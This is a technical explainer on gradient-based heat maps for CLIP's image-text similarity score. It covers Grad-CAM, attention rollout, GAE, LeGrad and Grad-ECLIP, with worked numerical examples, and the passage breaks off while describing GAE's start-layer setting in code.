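# Gradient-Based Heat Maps for CLIP: Tracing an Image-Text Similarity Score Through Transformer Layers to Pixels and Words

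## How CLIP computes a matching score, and what a heat map of it should show

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns the image into a vector, and a separate encoder turns the text into a vector of the same length. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. People use the score to search pictures by description. They also use it to classify images without training a classifier, by writing one caption per category and picking the caption with the highest score.

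The score is a single number, so it doesn't show which parts of the image or which words produced it. A heat map is meant to show this by colouring the image or shading the words, most strongly where the input mattered most to the score. Gradient-based methods compute the map from derivatives of the score taken inside the encoders, so understanding these methods requires some knowledge of what the encoders do.

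### From pixels to an image vector

*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a photo of a dog and the caption "a dog is playing with frisbee" to compare explanation methods. Most of its experiments use the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, whose image encoder is a Vision Transformer, the architecture that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The "B" stands for the base size, and the 16 means that each patch is 16 pixels on a side.

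The encoder first cuts the 224 × 224 pixel photo into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The encoder places one extra token, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. Its starting vector is learned in training and is the same for every image. The encoder then adds a position vector to each of the 197 tokens, because later steps could not otherwise distinguish the top left of the photo from the bottom right.

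The tokens now pass through 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network (MLP). Attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, is the step in which tokens exchange information. From the vector of every token $i$ the layer computes three shorter vectors by learned linear maps: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$ measures how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$. A softmax, which exponentiates these numbers and divides by their sum, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

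$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention map, and $o_i$, the attention output of token $i$, is the weighted sum of the value vectors it receives. $d$ is the dimension of a key vector, 64 in this model. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

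Every layer runs this procedure 12 times in parallel, with different linear maps for each run. Each run is called a head and has its own attention map of 197 by 197 weights, so the image encoder's 12 layers produce 144 attention maps for one photo. The layer joins the 12 outputs of 64 numbers end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies this vector by a matrix $W_O$.

The layer then adds this result to the token's old vector instead of overwriting it. An addition of this kind is a residual connection, and the MLP has one too. With $\ell$ for the layer and $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector of token $i$ after it, the two steps are

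$$u_i = x_i^{\ell-1} + W_O\, o_i^{\ell}, \qquad x_i^{\ell} = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. The queries, keys and values also come from normalised vectors.

The MLP processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. The class token starts out identical for every photo. Any information about the dog in its final vector must therefore have come through its 12 attention outputs, $o_{cls}^{1}$ to $o_{cls}^{12}$. Because of the residual connections, that final vector is the sum of the starting vector and 24 other vectors, two from each layer.

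After layer 12, the encoder takes only the class token, normalises it again, and multiplies it by a final matrix that reduces it from 768 numbers to 512. The result is the image vector $F_I$.

### The caption and the cosine

The text encoder is also a transformer, with 12 layers of 8 attention heads each, and it represents each token as 512 numbers. It lowercases the caption, splits it into words and word pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds a start token and an end-of-text token. The maximum caption length is 76 tokens in the paper and 77 in OpenAI's released code.

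Attention in the text encoder runs in one direction only. A mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so that "dog" can draw on "a" but not on "frisbee". The end-of-text token comes after all the words and is therefore the only one with access to the complete caption. The encoder normalises its final vector and projects it to 512 numbers, which gives the text vector $F_T$. The matching score is then

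$$S = \cos(F_I, F_T) = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I \rVert\, \lVert F_T \rVert}$$

Training adjusted both encoders only through this score, $S$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. The training objective raised $S$ for these true pairs and lowered it for the other billion or so pairings in each batch.

Small differences in $S$ can produce large differences in the probabilities assigned to captions. The program on OpenAI's *CLIP* code page returns the cosine times 100, and its example compares an image of a diagram with three captions. A softmax over the three results gives 99.3% to "a diagram", 0.4% to "a dog" and 0.3% to "a cat". These percentages imply that the cosine for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog". A heat map of $S$ explains the cosine for one caption, not the 99.3%, which also depends on the other captions. The factor of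 100 doesn't change the pattern in the map, because it multiplies every value equally.

For the image encoder of ViT-B/16 the notation comes to this:

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell$ | layer, counted from the input | 1 to 12 |
| $x_i^{\ell}$ | vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$; $i = cls$ for the class token | 768 |
| $q_i,\ k_i,\ v_i$ | query, key and value of token $i$ | 64 each, per head |
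| $A^{\ell}$ | attention map; $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the output of token $i$ | 197 × 197, per head |
| $o_i^{\ell}$ | attention output of token $i$, heads joined | 768 |
| $F_I,\ F_T$ | image vector and text vector | 512 each |
| $S$ | matching score | one number |
| $H_i$ | heat-map value of token $i$ | one number |

Zhao and colleagues number the layers from last to first, so their layer 0 is layer 12 in the table.

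### Where the gradient is, and where it is zero

The gradient of $S$ with respect to a vector inside the network is the list of partial derivatives of $S$, one for each number in the vector. It tells how the score responds to a nudge. If a vector $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$S(x + \delta) \approx S(x) + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x} \cdot \delta$$

These methods take little compute because a single backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives the gradient at every intermediate vector. However, the approximation only holds for small changes. Blanking out a patch is a large change, so the gradient can be a poor estimate of how much the patch contributed to the score.

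The caption enters at the very top. Hold the text vector fixed and differentiate the cosine with respect to the image vector:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial F_I} = \frac{1}{\lVert F_I \rVert} \left( \frac{F_T}{\lVert F_T \rVert} - S\, \frac{F_I}{\lVert F_I \rVert} \right)$$

The gradient of the matching score with respect to the image vector points in the direction of the text vector minus its component along the image vector. The backward pass carries this gradient down through the layers, so a new caption changes the gradients throughout the image encoder.

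Almost everywhere, that is. Only the class token leaves layer 12 for the score. The 196 patch tokens of that layer go nowhere, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i^{12}} = 0 \quad \text{for every patch } i$$

Replacing all 196 final patch vectors with random numbers does not change $S$ at all, so the zero is exact. Zhao and colleagues point this out for CLIP, and Cheng (2025) does so for Vision Transformers that classify images, where the final patch tokens go untrained for the same reason. CLIP's patch features are poor at matching a local part of the image to a phrase. In *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute this well-known weakness to training that explicitly optimised only the class token.

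A heat map therefore can't be made by taking the gradient at the encoder's final grid of patch vectors and colouring each patch accordingly, because the map would be blank. The gradient has to be taken earlier, at one of two places. The first is the attention step of layer 12. The class token's output there is a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each patch. These values receive a gradient, as do the keys and the class token's row of the attention map, but the other 196 rows of that map get none. The second is the output of layer 11 or any earlier layer, where all 197 tokens can still affect the score. But by then each patch token has mixed in content from other patches over several layers, so a large gradient at position $i$ may not concern only what the photo shows at position $i$.

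The text encoder has the same structure. $S$ depends on its last layer only through the end-of-text token, so the gradient of $S$ with respect to the final vectors of "dog" and "frisbee" is zero.

Some later models use an attentional pooler, which is one more attention step after the last layer, with a learned query that is the same for every image. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps this design from the earlier SigLIP model. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) explains that SigLIP 2 has no class token and that its pooler draws on all the final patch tokens. Those tokens therefore do receive a gradient, and methods designed around the class token need some adapting.

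### What a heat map claims

A heat map for the dog photo assigns a number $H_i$ to each of the 196 patches and spreads these numbers over the pixels. It is meant to show which patches moved the score more than others for this image and this text. Because the map describes CLIP's behavior, it can be correct even when it highlights patches that seem irrelevant. If CLIP matched the photo to the caption largely because frisbee pictures tend to have lawns in them, the correct map highlights the grass. A map for the words is meant to show which words moved the score more than others, with the image held fixed.

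Raw attention maps cannot explain why one caption scores higher than another, because the caption plays no part in the image encoder. Many published figures show the class token's attention row in layer 12, which holds one weight per patch and requires no gradient. That row is identical for "a dog" and "a frisbee", even if their scores differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore class raw attention as text-agnostic, along with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers. An attentional pooler has the same limitation. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, a 2026 paper on robot vision, notes that SigLIP's pooling map is text-agnostic because its query is a single learned vector.

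Attention weights also don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the score. A patch can have a large weight and a value vector that pulls the image vector away from the text, which lowers the score. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to purely attention-based explanations, which may fail to separate positive from negative contributions. A gradient of $S$ has a sign, and the gradient depends on the caption.

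Two standards apply to the finished map. Faithfulness is how well the map ranks patches or words by their actual effect on the model's output. Localisation is how well it overlaps the object the text names, whether or not the model used that region.

Faithfulness is the property that matters for an explanation, and it is harder to check than localisation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A heat map that closely covers the dog is very plausible. Nobody can look up which evidence a network used, so researchers rely on proxies, such as removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the score changes. Localisation can be checked more directly against outlines and boxes that people drew around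 objects, but these record only where the dog is and contain no information about CLIP.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) observe in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that a faithful map will localise badly if the model relies on an object's surroundings, and that an unfaithful map can still locate the object. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports similar mismatches in an experiment with detectors of AI-generated images. One test counted how often a map's peak fell inside the annotated region. A simple edge map, included as a trivial control, succeeded on 65% of 200 images, while the best explanation method that returned a map for every image succeeded on 60.5%. Another method beat the control for faithfulness, but its maps overlapped the annotated regions less well than a random map did.

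## Taking the gradient of the score inside one layer

The backward pass begins at the cosine, and a property of the cosine affects every map built on it. Let $t = F_T/\lVert F_T\rVert$ and $f = F_I/\lVert F_I\rVert$ be the text and image vectors scaled to length 1, so that $S = t \cdot f$. In this notation the gradient of $S$ with respect to $F_I$, given earlier, is $(t - S f)/\lVert F_I\rVert$. The term $-Sf$ comes from differentiating the length $\lVert F_I\rVert$ in the denominator of the cosine. Because of it, the dot product of the gradient with the image vector itself is zero:

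$$\frac{t - S f}{\lVert F_I \rVert} \cdot F_I = (t - S f) \cdot f = S - S = 0$$

Geometrically, stretching the image vector leaves its angle to the text vector unchanged, so the score has no slope in that direction.

### Contributions that sum to zero

A common way to split a score into parts is to multiply each component of the image vector by the score's gradient with respect to that component. If the score is a dot product with a fixed text vector, these products add up to the score. If it is a cosine similarity, they add up to zero, however well the caption fits the image.

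A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the text vector be $(1, 0)$ and the image vector $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $S = 0.6$. Suppose the image vector is the sum of $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (1, 3)$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution with the length held at 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Contribution through the normalisation | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Actual change in $S$ when the part is removed | −0.28 | +0.29 | |

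Part $b$ points somewhat towards the text, so it gets a positive share when the length is held fixed. But it points there less closely than the whole vector does, and removing it raises the cosine from 0.60 to 0.89. The gradient through the normalisation correctly gives $b$ a negative value, but we can't use it to say that a part supplied, for example, a third of the score.

CLIP's image encoder also applies layer normalisation to the class token's final vector, $x_{cls}^{12}$, before projecting it. The output of layer normalisation does not depend on the length of its input, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient at $x_{cls}^{12}$ is therefore at right angles to $x_{cls}^{12}$, even if the score is a dot product instead of a cosine. Since $x_{cls}^{12}$ is the sum of a starting vector and 24 additions from the layers, the 25 gradient-weighted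 contributions sum to zero, apart from the effect of that constant.

The backward pass is linear in the gradient that enters it, so before any clipping, the map for $S$ equals the map obtained by sending back $t$, minus $S$ times the map obtained by sending back $f$, all divided by the image vector's length. The subtracted map comes from the cosine's extra term. Its pattern is the same for every caption and marks whatever shaped the image vector in general, while $S$ sets how much of it to remove. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) reports CLIP outputs of 29.1 and 35.1 for two matching image-text pairs, or cosines of about 0.29 and 0.35. At those values the gradient points 17 to 21 degrees away from the text vector. This correction is moderate, but it can change the sign of a patch's contribution when that contribution is close to zero.

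Published implementations differ in whether the gradient passes through the normalisation of the image and text vectors. Towhee (2022), an open-source library with a port of GAE (Generic Attention-model Explainability) for CLIP, differentiates the model's image-text output. OpenAI's original CLIP code and the version in another library, MindFormers, compute that output after dividing both vectors by their lengths, so the gradient passes through the normalisation. Some Grad-CAM code for the convolutional version of CLIP skips the normalisation and starts the backward pass at the image vector, using the text vector as the gradient.

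For Grad-ECLIP, Zhao and colleagues define the score as a cosine but assume vectors of length 1 when they split it into a sum over layers. That split holds for a dot product, but the gradient of the cosine contains the extra $-Sf$ term and gives different weights. Bousselham and colleagues define LeGrad's score as a dot product of text and image embeddings, which could mean either a cosine or an unscaled dot product. The usage example on their code page scales the text vector to length 1 and passes the image to a library function.

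### Three places to read the gradient

Inside a layer, the gradient can be taken at the patch tokens, the attention weights or the attention output, and its shape differs at each. In ViT-B/16, the patch tokens give 196 gradients of 768 numbers each, and a method has to reduce each gradient to a single value. The gradient at the class token's attention weights has one number per token and head, so it is already close to a heat map. The gradient at the class token's attention output $o_{cls}$ is a single list of 768 numbers with no positions, so a method has to combine it with a quantity that varies by position to produce a map.

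The value vectors can supply the positions, and the result then coincides with the gradient at the attention weights. Take a layer with one head. The class token's output is $o_{cls} = \sum_j A_{cls,j}\, v_j$. Raise the weight $A_{cls,i}$ by a small $\varepsilon$ while holding the value vectors and the other weights fixed, and $o_{cls}$ moves by $\varepsilon v_i$. The weight has no other route to the score. By the chain rule,

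$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{cls,i}} = \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}[c]}\, \frac{\partial o_{cls}[c]}{\partial A_{cls,i}} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}} \cdot v_i$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the vector. Cui and Fan, who also argue that Grad-ECLIP explains an altered model, prove the identity in matrix form for the whole attention map at once. They use it to unify two families of methods. GAE and its relatives weight attention maps by their gradients, while Grad-ECLIP weights value vectors by the gradient at the attention output and had passed for a new approach. Cui and Fan rebuilt Grad-ECLIP from attention gradients and compared the two versions on 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 samples from the captioned photo collection MS COCO. The results agreed up to small discrepancies, which they attribute to rounding, random processes and details of the code.

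The proof assumes one head because both versions of the method merge the heads of the layer they explain. In an unmodified layer, the identity holds separately for each head, using that head's 64 entries of the gradient and value vectors. Adding the attention gradients of all 12 heads gives the dot product of the full 768-entry vectors, so the equivalence still holds in the original model when only the gradient is used. It fails when each head's gradient is multiplied by that head's own attention weights, because one average attention map cannot reproduce 12 different ones.

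The identity also holds for every row of the attention map, so the gradient at $A_{ij}$ is the gradient at $o_i$ dotted with $v_j$. In layer 12, this gradient is nonzero only in the class token's row. In earlier layers, all 197 rows can have nonzero gradients, and a method that uses the full attention map then includes patch-to-patch paths that one based only on $o_{cls}$ leaves out. The two families can therefore produce different maps below the last layer, even though they share the identity.

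### Three patches, worked through

This example has one head and three patches, and it leaves out the class token's attention to itself. Each value vector has two entries, and the gradient at the attention output is $(0.5, 1)$.

| Patch | Attention | Value | Gradient alone | Gradient × attention | Clipped product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
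| 3 | 0.1 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |

For the same head, image and caption, the raw attention makes patch 1 look three and a half times as important as patch 2, while the gradient alone makes patch 2 look four times as important as patch 1. Multiplying the two makes the patches look almost equally important.

The gradient for patch 2, which is 2, is the rate at which the score would rise if the class token attended more to that patch. The product, 0.40, estimates what the patch contributes at its current attention weight. Cui and Fan describe the product as a linear approximation of the contribution of the current attention, and the gradient alone as an indication of where attention should increase. The products add up to 0.70, which equals the gradient dotted with the attention output $(0.6, 0.4)$. This sum need not equal the score, because a linear approximation also has a constant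 term, which the products omit.

The rates also assume that each weight can move independently, whereas softmax weights must add up to 1. Let $z_i$ be the scaled query-key similarity for patch $i$ before the softmax. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = A_{cls,i} \left( \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}} \cdot v_i - \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_{cls}} \cdot o_{cls} \right)$$

For the three patches, this gives −0.14, 0.26 and −0.12. Patch 1 has a positive attention gradient, yet a slightly better match between its key and the class token's query would lower the score, because the extra attention would be taken partly from patch 2. A positive attention gradient means that the patch's value vector pushes the score up, not that attending to this patch is better than attending to the others.

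LeGrad uses the gradient alone, while GAE multiplies it by the attention. Bousselham and colleagues argue for the gradient alone because some tokens, often in the background of the image, collect a lot of attention but have almost no influence on the score. Multiplying by the gradient dims these tokens, but may not dim them enough. Suppose a background patch has attention 0.5 and gradient 0.02, while a patch on the dog has attention 0.005 and gradient 1. The products are 0.01 and 0.005, so the background still looks twice as bright as the dog. With the gradient alone, the dog looks 50 times as bright as the background.

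Using the gradient alone also has a drawback. If the class token gave the dog patch an attention weight of only 0.00001, the gradient would still be about 1, and the map would show the patch just as brightly even though the head barely used it. The gradient alone is closer to a map of what could move the score, so the product of gradient and attention weight is a more direct estimate of what did move it in this image.

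### What clipping removes

Most of these methods set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. In the table, this changes patch 3 from −0.05 to 0 and raises the total from 0.70 to 0.75. Patch 3 lowered the score, but the finished map gives it the same colour as a patch with no influence. The map therefore doesn't show which patches lowered the score, which a reader needs to know to understand why a caption scored poorly.

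Clipping the gradient before multiplying by attention gives the same result as clipping the product afterwards, because attention weights are never negative. With several heads, however, it matters whether a method clips before or after combining them. If a patch has a value of 2 in one head and −1.5 in another, adding the values and then clipping gives 0.5, while clipping each value and then adding gives 2. Towhee's port of GAE clips within each head and then averages, and LeGrad does the same with its gradients. Grad-ECLIP sums over all channels and clips once at the end. A patch with positive values in some heads and negative values in others can therefore look strong in one method's map and weak in another's.

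The choice of normalisation also affects the result of clipping. In the two-part example, $b$ contributed 0.20 with the length held fixed and −0.16 through the normalisation. Clipping keeps the first value and sets the second to zero, so two programs that both "keep the positive contributions" of the same image may keep different patches.

There is some evidence that clipping improves the ranking of patches. Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, keeping a growing fraction of the negative gradients, from none to all. Both of their pixel-removal scores got steadily worse, though by at most about 2.5 percentage points. On the larger ViT-H/14, clipping improved one score and left the other unchanged. Clipping may help because the method averages over heads, and negative values would otherwise cancel strong positive ones. These results are weak evidence about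 patches that count against a caption, since a clipped map doesn't rank them among themselves.

### Grad-CAM without a feature map

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is an older method for convolutional networks, and many people apply it to CLIP. In a convolutional network each channel of a layer is a small image that shows where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels and clips the negatives. Carried over to the token vectors of a Vision Transformer, the recipe becomes

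$$w = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}, \qquad H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the average. The final patch tokens of CLIP have no gradient, so Zhao and colleagues used the output of the penultimate layer. The maps did highlight the object, but they also lit up unrelated points in the background, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the layer features of a Vision Transformer are unsuitable for this kind of method.

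The formula suggests that this happens because Grad-CAM replaces each patch's own gradient with the average over all tokens. After layer 11, a patch can affect the score only through its key and value in layer 12. If the class token barely attends to the patch there, the patch's own gradient is almost zero, but Grad-CAM still gives the patch a high value in the heat map if its vector points along the average gradient.

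Layer normalisation makes the problem worse because layer 12 computes its keys and values from normalised vectors. Changing the length of a patch vector at the output of layer 11 therefore has no effect on the score, so each patch's gradient is at right angles to its vector and their dot product is zero. Anything Grad-CAM shows at this point comes entirely from the gradients of other tokens.

Applying Grad-CAM to the attention maps avoids that problem, but it limits how much the caption can change the heat map. The variant that Bousselham and colleagues call AttentionCAM averages the gradient over each head's attention map in the last layer to get one weight per head, then adds up the weighted maps. The three-patch example has only one head, so the result has exactly the same pattern as the raw attention, 0.7 to 0.2 to 0.1. With 12 heads, the caption can change only the 12 weights. It can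 favour one head over another, but if all the heads attend to the same background patch, no set of positive weights will remove that patch from the heat map.

Some versions of CLIP have a convolutional image encoder, which posed different difficulties. *gScoreCAM* (2022) notes that plain gradients at the pixels often give noisy heat maps, and that CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, cannot be applied to these encoders because it needs an average over all positions followed by a classification layer, and CLIP has neither.

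For transformers, "Grad-CAM" does not even identify one procedure. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, distinguish six places in a layer that could stand in for the convolutional feature map. In CLIP's last layer these places differ in whether any gradient reaches them:

| Place in the layer | Gradient in layer 12 of CLIP |
|---|---|
| Normalised tokens entering the attention step | all tokens |
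| Attention map | class token's row only |
| Attention output of each head | class token only |
| Normalised tokens entering the MLP | class token only |
| MLP output | class token only |
| Layer output | class token only |

A user must also choose the weights, which can be either the average of the patch tokens' gradients or the class token's gradient. For the last three places in the table, the average gives a blank map in layer 12. The class token's gradient gives a map with plenty of colour, but the patch vectors it colours have no influence on the score.

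Six places, two weightings and 12 layers give 144 possible maps for one image and one target. Choosing whether to clip before or after combining heads adds more. Wall and colleagues computed examples for a photo of a soft-coated wheaten terrier with a ViT-B/16 classifier. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last one. If someone tries several settings and publishes the most convincing map, readers can't tell that it was selected for plausibility.

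Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to Vision Transformers, 54 of them on vision-language models. Only 26 of the 175 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did, and 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks. The papers came from the Computer Vision Foundation's open-access repository, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal IEEE Access, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

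The ambiguity also affects comparisons between explanation methods for CLIP. Zhao and colleagues' Grad-CAM baseline uses the penultimate layer. Bousselham and colleagues tried several layers of ViT-B/16 and chose layer 8, and they included the class token in the average because that scored slightly better. Both papers report that their new method beats Grad-CAM, but their Grad-CAM baselines differ.

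## GAE: combining layers by matrix multiplication

The patch tokens have exchanged content eleven times before they reach layer 12. The class token may draw heavily on the token at the dog's ear in that layer, but some of that token's content may have come from the frisbee. A gradient taken in layer 12 alone would credit the ear. GAE is meant to trace the credit back to the original patches. It keeps a table of how much of each input token has reached each current token and updates it at every layer with a matrix multiplication.

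### From rollout to GAE

The table comes from attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed for language models. Rollout treats the attention maps as a graph in which each weight is the share of information that passes from one token to another. The weight of a path through several layers is the product of the weights along it, and an input token's total influence is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the layers' attention maps computes this sum. Before multiplying, Abnar and Zuidema average each map over its heads. To represent the residual connection, they then average the result equally with the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere).

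Rollout was tested on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Raw attention and rollout were both compared with how much the probability of the correct answer changed when each word was blanked out in turn. Over 2,000 sentences, raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, while rollout reached 0.71. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46 for raw attention and 0.54 for rollout. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 and 0.13, so rollout was hardly better than raw attention there and neither was much use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout to describe propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the token vectors.

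Rollout gives every head the same weight, ignores the caption, and can't distinguish a patch that raises the score from one that lowers it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed all three problems in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), with a method they later called Transformer Attribution. It still multiplies matrices across layers, but it replaces the averaged attention weights with the positive part of gradient times relevance.

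Relevance here comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that puts a relevance of 1 on the output for the chosen class and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs according to what they contributed. The total is supposed to stay the same from layer to layer, but transformers make that difficult. The two branches of a residual connection can receive relevances of 1,001 and −1,000, which still add up to 1 but swamp the other values, and passing relevance through a product of two matrices does not conserve the total. Chefer and colleagues added a normalisation step to handle both cases.

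The earlier method required a custom backward rule for every type of layer in the network and covered only self-attention, in which tokens attend to other tokens of the same sequence. Later in 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced GAE in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. GAE replaces the relevance with the plain attention weight, so it needs only the attention maps and their gradients, which any deep-learning library can supply. It also adds rules for models in which text tokens attend to image tokens or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues call it GAME, Bousselham and colleagues call it CheferCAM, and other papers use GenAtt or TransMM.

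### The rule

For CLIP's image encoder, GAE runs as follows.

1. Compute the matching score $S$ for the image and caption, keeping the attention map of every layer and head. Then run the backward pass to get the gradient of $S$ at each map.
2. Set $R = I$, the identity matrix, with one row and one column for each of the 197 tokens.
3. Go through the layers from the input upwards. In each layer, multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. Then update $R$:

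$$\bar{A}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{\text{heads}} \left( \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^{\ell}} \odot A^{\ell} \right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{\ell} R$$

4. Read the class token's row of $R$ and drop its first entry, which is the class token's score for itself. The other 196 numbers are the heat map.

Here $h$ is the number of heads, $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and the superscript $+$ sets negative entries to zero. The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token $j$ has reached token $i$ so far. Before any attention step, each token contains only its own information, so $R$ starts as the identity matrix.

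The update has two terms because a layer does two things to a token. The residual connection carries the old vector forward, so row $i$ of $R$ keeps everything it already held. Attention then adds content from other tokens, and each of them brings along its own row of $R$. That is the term $\bar{A}^{\ell}R$. Written out for 12 layers, the result is

$$R = (I + \bar{A}^{12})(I + \bar{A}^{11}) \cdots (I + \bar{A}^{1})$$

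Rollout has the same form, with plain attention in place of $\bar{A}$. It averages attention with the identity matrix, which only halves each factor and doesn't affect the pattern. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each subset of the layers. In each term, relevance moves between tokens in the chosen layers and stays where it is in the others.

### Two layers, worked through

Take a class token and two patches. In layer 1, $\bar{A}$ has an entry of 0.1 from the class token to patch 1 and an entry of 0.5 from patch 1 to patch 2. In layer 2, the class token has entries of 0.2 for patch 1 and 0.1 for patch 2. All other entries are zero. With rows and columns in the order class token, patch 1, patch 2, the table after layer 1 is

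$$R = I + \bar{A}^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Patch 1 now contains itself and some of patch 2. In layer 2 the class token keeps its own row and adds 0.2 times the row of patch 1 and 0.1 times the row of patch 2:

$$(1,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 0.2\,(0,\ 1,\ 0.5) + 0.1\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (1,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$$

The final scores are 0.3 for patch 1 and 0.2 for patch 2. Half of patch 2's score comes directly from layer 2. The other half, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, arrives through patch 1. Other ways of combining the same numbers give quite different maps:

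| Rule | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Class token's rows added across layers | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Multiplication without the identity | 0 | 0.1 |
| GAE | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Without the identity matrix, the product includes only paths that move to another token in every layer. Patch 1 disappears from the map, although the class token takes information from it in both layers.

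### What the product does not measure

Rollout multiplies proportions along a path, which gives another proportion, but GAE multiplies estimates of changes in the final score $S$. The 0.5 from patch 1 to patch 2 is an attention weight times the gradient of $S$, and this gradient already accounts for everything layer 2 does with patch 1. Multiplying it by 0.2, another estimated change in $S$, counts the later layer twice and produces a quantity in units of the score squared.

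The factor of 100 in the output of OpenAI's CLIP code therefore changes a GAE map over several layers, although it makes no difference to a map from a single layer. If the numbers in the example came from the output multiplied by 100, using the cosine itself would make every entry of $\bar{A}$ 100 times smaller. The final scores would be 0.003 for patch 1 and 0.00101 for patch 2, so patch 1 would score about three times as high as patch 2 instead of one and a half times. When the gradients are small, the paths through other patches contribute almost nothing, and GAE comes close to adding the class token's rows.

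Chefer and colleagues note that the accumulated values are typically small because of the gradients. They rescale the rows to compensate, but only in the rules for attention between two modalities. Those rules don't apply to CLIP because its encoders never attend to each other.

The update to $R$ also omits value vectors and feed-forward blocks. Both affect the gradients, as the identity in the previous section showed for value vectors, but $R$ treats a token's content as a uniform mixture. Suppose the token at the dog's ear takes in information about the frisbee in layer 3, and the class token uses that information in layer 7. If the class token attends to the ear token again in layer 9, this time for information about the ear, GAE still assigns part of the layer 9 credit to the frisbee.

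GAE also drops negative evidence in every layer, so the entries of $R$ never decrease. A patch that supports the caption in layer 5 but counts against it in layer 9 keeps all its earlier relevance.

### GAE in CLIP code, and the start-layer setting

Towhee's port builds on the original GAE code and applies the rule to CLIP's two encoders separately. It makes one table for the image tokens and another for the text tokens, and no relevance passes between them. The image and caption affect each other's tables only through the gradients.

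For the image, the code reads the class token's row. For the text, it reads the end-of-text token's row, drops the entries for the start and end-of-text tokens, and divides the remaining values by their sum. The word scores therefore sum to 1, so a word can score high even when the caption fits the image badly.

The code has a setting for the layer at which the loop begins, with a separate value for each encoder. Both default to 11. Since the code counts layers from 0, a value of 11 skips the first eleven layers of a 12-layer encoder and leaves only the last. The calculation then reduces to

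$$R = I + \bar{A}^{12} I = I + \bar{A}^{12}$$

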